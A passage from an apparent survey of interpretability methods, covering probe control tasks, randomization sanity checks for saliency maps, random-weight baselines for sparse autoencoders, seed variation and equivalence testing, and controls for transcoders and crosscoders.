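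Control accuracy depends on how easily the activations reveal each word, as well as on the classifier. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) finds that it drops substantially when the activations come from a random model. Hewitt and Liang suggest that ELMo's second layer may be more selective partly because word identity is harder to read there. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike real language, where a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly one can encode the labels given the activations, which penalizes complicated classifiers without tuning them for selectivity.

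Control tasks are still used despite these objections. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies one to part-of-speech tagging, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents selectivity as the way to check a probe's accuracy.

### Randomization tests for saliency maps

Researchers who study image classifiers had a similar problem with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly matter most for a classifier's decision. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that an edge detector produces convincing maps without using the classifier at all. They proposed two tests:

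1. **Randomize the model.** Replace the classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top, and check whether the map changes.
2. **Randomize the data.** Train the same architecture on shuffled labels until it has memorized them, and compare its maps with those of the properly trained classifier.

A method that passes should produce clearly different maps when layers are made random. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation failed because its maps barely changed even when every layer was random. For two other methods, the result depended on the measurement. Their maps still looked like the bird in the picture after several layers had become random, but the correlation with the original map fell to about zero when Adebayo and colleagues considered whether each pixel counted for or against the decision.

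Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, showed that the choice of images can determine whether a method passes the test. If a picture contains only a handwritten digit, the maps for a trained and a random classifier may both correctly highlight the digit. They therefore built pictures with two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a classifier for which only the espresso mattered. On tasks like this one, Guided Backpropagation passed as well. Similar maps for trained and random classifiers may therefore result from an easy task. Because both methods now passed, the test couldn't show which was better.

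The same caution applies to SAEs, so comparisons of trained and random networks should include concepts that can't be identified from a single token, as the board-game experiments did.

Others have extended the approach. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both tests to networks that locate objects in pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study that found apparent activity in a dead salmon, proposes a formal hypothesis test in which a finding has to be stronger in the trained network than in randomized ones. The paper rightly calls this a low bar, because passing the test shows that training mattered but not that the explanation is correct.

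### A checklist for new SAEs

For anyone who presents a new kind of SAE and uses standard metrics to argue that it learns meaningful features, Korznikov and colleagues recommend four steps:

1. Train the three frozen baselines alongside the new SAE, with the same data and settings. Use covariance-matched vectors for the frozen decoder and uniform ones for the other two.
2. Evaluate all four on every metric that the argument relies on.
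3. Use several seeds where possible, to check that the gaps are stable.
4. Look at the gap on each metric separately instead of giving a single verdict of pass or fail.

This checklist takes little compute and is much better than having no baseline, but its first step can go wrong. On Llama-3-8B, a covariance-matched frozen decoder with JumpReLU is the dead dictionary. Following the checklist literally would mean comparing the trained SAE's probing score of 0.80 with that dictionary's 0.50, even though the uniform version of the same baseline scores 0.69. Experimenters should check that a baseline works before comparing a trained SAE with it. The checklist also has no completely untrained dictionary, no raw activations and no variation in width, so it can show that some learning matters but not how much width contributes.

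### Seeds, significance and equality

Korznikov and colleagues trained each SAE with three seeds and tested whether full training was better than each of five frozen variants, for two architectures and three layers. Full training was significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for one-latent probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. If training made no difference, only one or two of each 30 comparisons should be significant at the 5% level. The comparisons aren't independent, because each trained SAE appears in five of them, but the results are still strong evidence that training helps.

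The frozen encoder, the strictest control for probing, was significantly worse in 11 of 12 probing comparisons. The soft-frozen decoder was not significantly worse in any of its six editing comparisons. The other four non-significant editing results all come from JumpReLU at Gemma's layer 19, where every SAE scored close to 0.5.

A non-significant gap doesn't show that two SAEs are equally good. At layer 12, the BatchTopK SAE beat the covariance-matched frozen decoder in probing by 0.029, a non-significant difference. With three seeds and the reported standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −0.02 to 0.08. The true gap could therefore be zero, or as large as the observed gap between the trained SAE and the frozen encoder.

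To support a claim of equality, an experimenter should run an equivalence test. This means choosing the largest difference that would be too small to matter and showing that the whole 90% confidence interval lies within that distance of zero. Here the interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.07, so the data support equality only to within 0.07, which is a third of the trained SAE's lead over guessing. Showing equality to within 0.02 would take around 20 seeds for each version, or 480 GPU-hours in total, even if there were no real difference.

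Some ways to reduce the noise take less compute. The SAEs in this experiment already share their starting weights and data order, so comparing them seed by seed might give narrower intervals than treating them as unrelated. More probing tasks would also help. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* compares one trained and one random dictionary for each model on the same items, and resamples those items 10,000 times to estimate the uncertainty. With only one dictionary of each kind per model, its intervals leave out the variation between dictionaries.

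That variation can be large. In the steering experiment on the astronomical model, three SAEs that differed only in their seed recovered 62.8%, 63.9% and 45.5% of the intended effect. An experimenter who used only one seed could have reported either a strong result or a mediocre one.

It also helps to decide in advance what would count as failure. Before running their random control, the symbolic-matching researchers wrote down that they would keep their claim if the SAE was significantly ahead on at least 12 of 16 tasks. If the random dictionary was within noise of the SAE on at least eight, they would instead attribute the result to sparse codes and rarity weighting.

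### Transcoders and crosscoders

Transcoders and crosscoders, which are related to SAEs, need somewhat different controls. A transcoder predicts a network component's output from its input, and a crosscoder uses one set of latents to reconstruct activations from several layers or models. Korznikov and colleagues tested neither. They expect the same freezing method to work but don't claim that the gaps would be similar.

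For a transcoder, the floor should include the best linear map from the component's input to its output, since that map may already explain much of the variance. A transcoder with a frozen random encoder is a regression on random features, which fit nonlinear functions poorly in high dimensions. If the component is substantially nonlinear, a random encoder may therefore fall further behind a trained one than it does in an SAE. Randomizing the whole network would change both the inputs and the function to be learned, so it would be cleaner to randomize only the component and keep the trained inputs.

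Researchers often use crosscoders to find which latents two models share, counting a latent as shared if its decoder vectors for both models are long. Freezing the decoder at random vectors of equal length would make every latent look shared, so it can't serve as a control here. A better control is to retrain the crosscoder after pairing each activation from one model with the other model's activation for an unrelated token. Any latent that looks shared after this retraining can't reflect a concept that both models represent in the same text.
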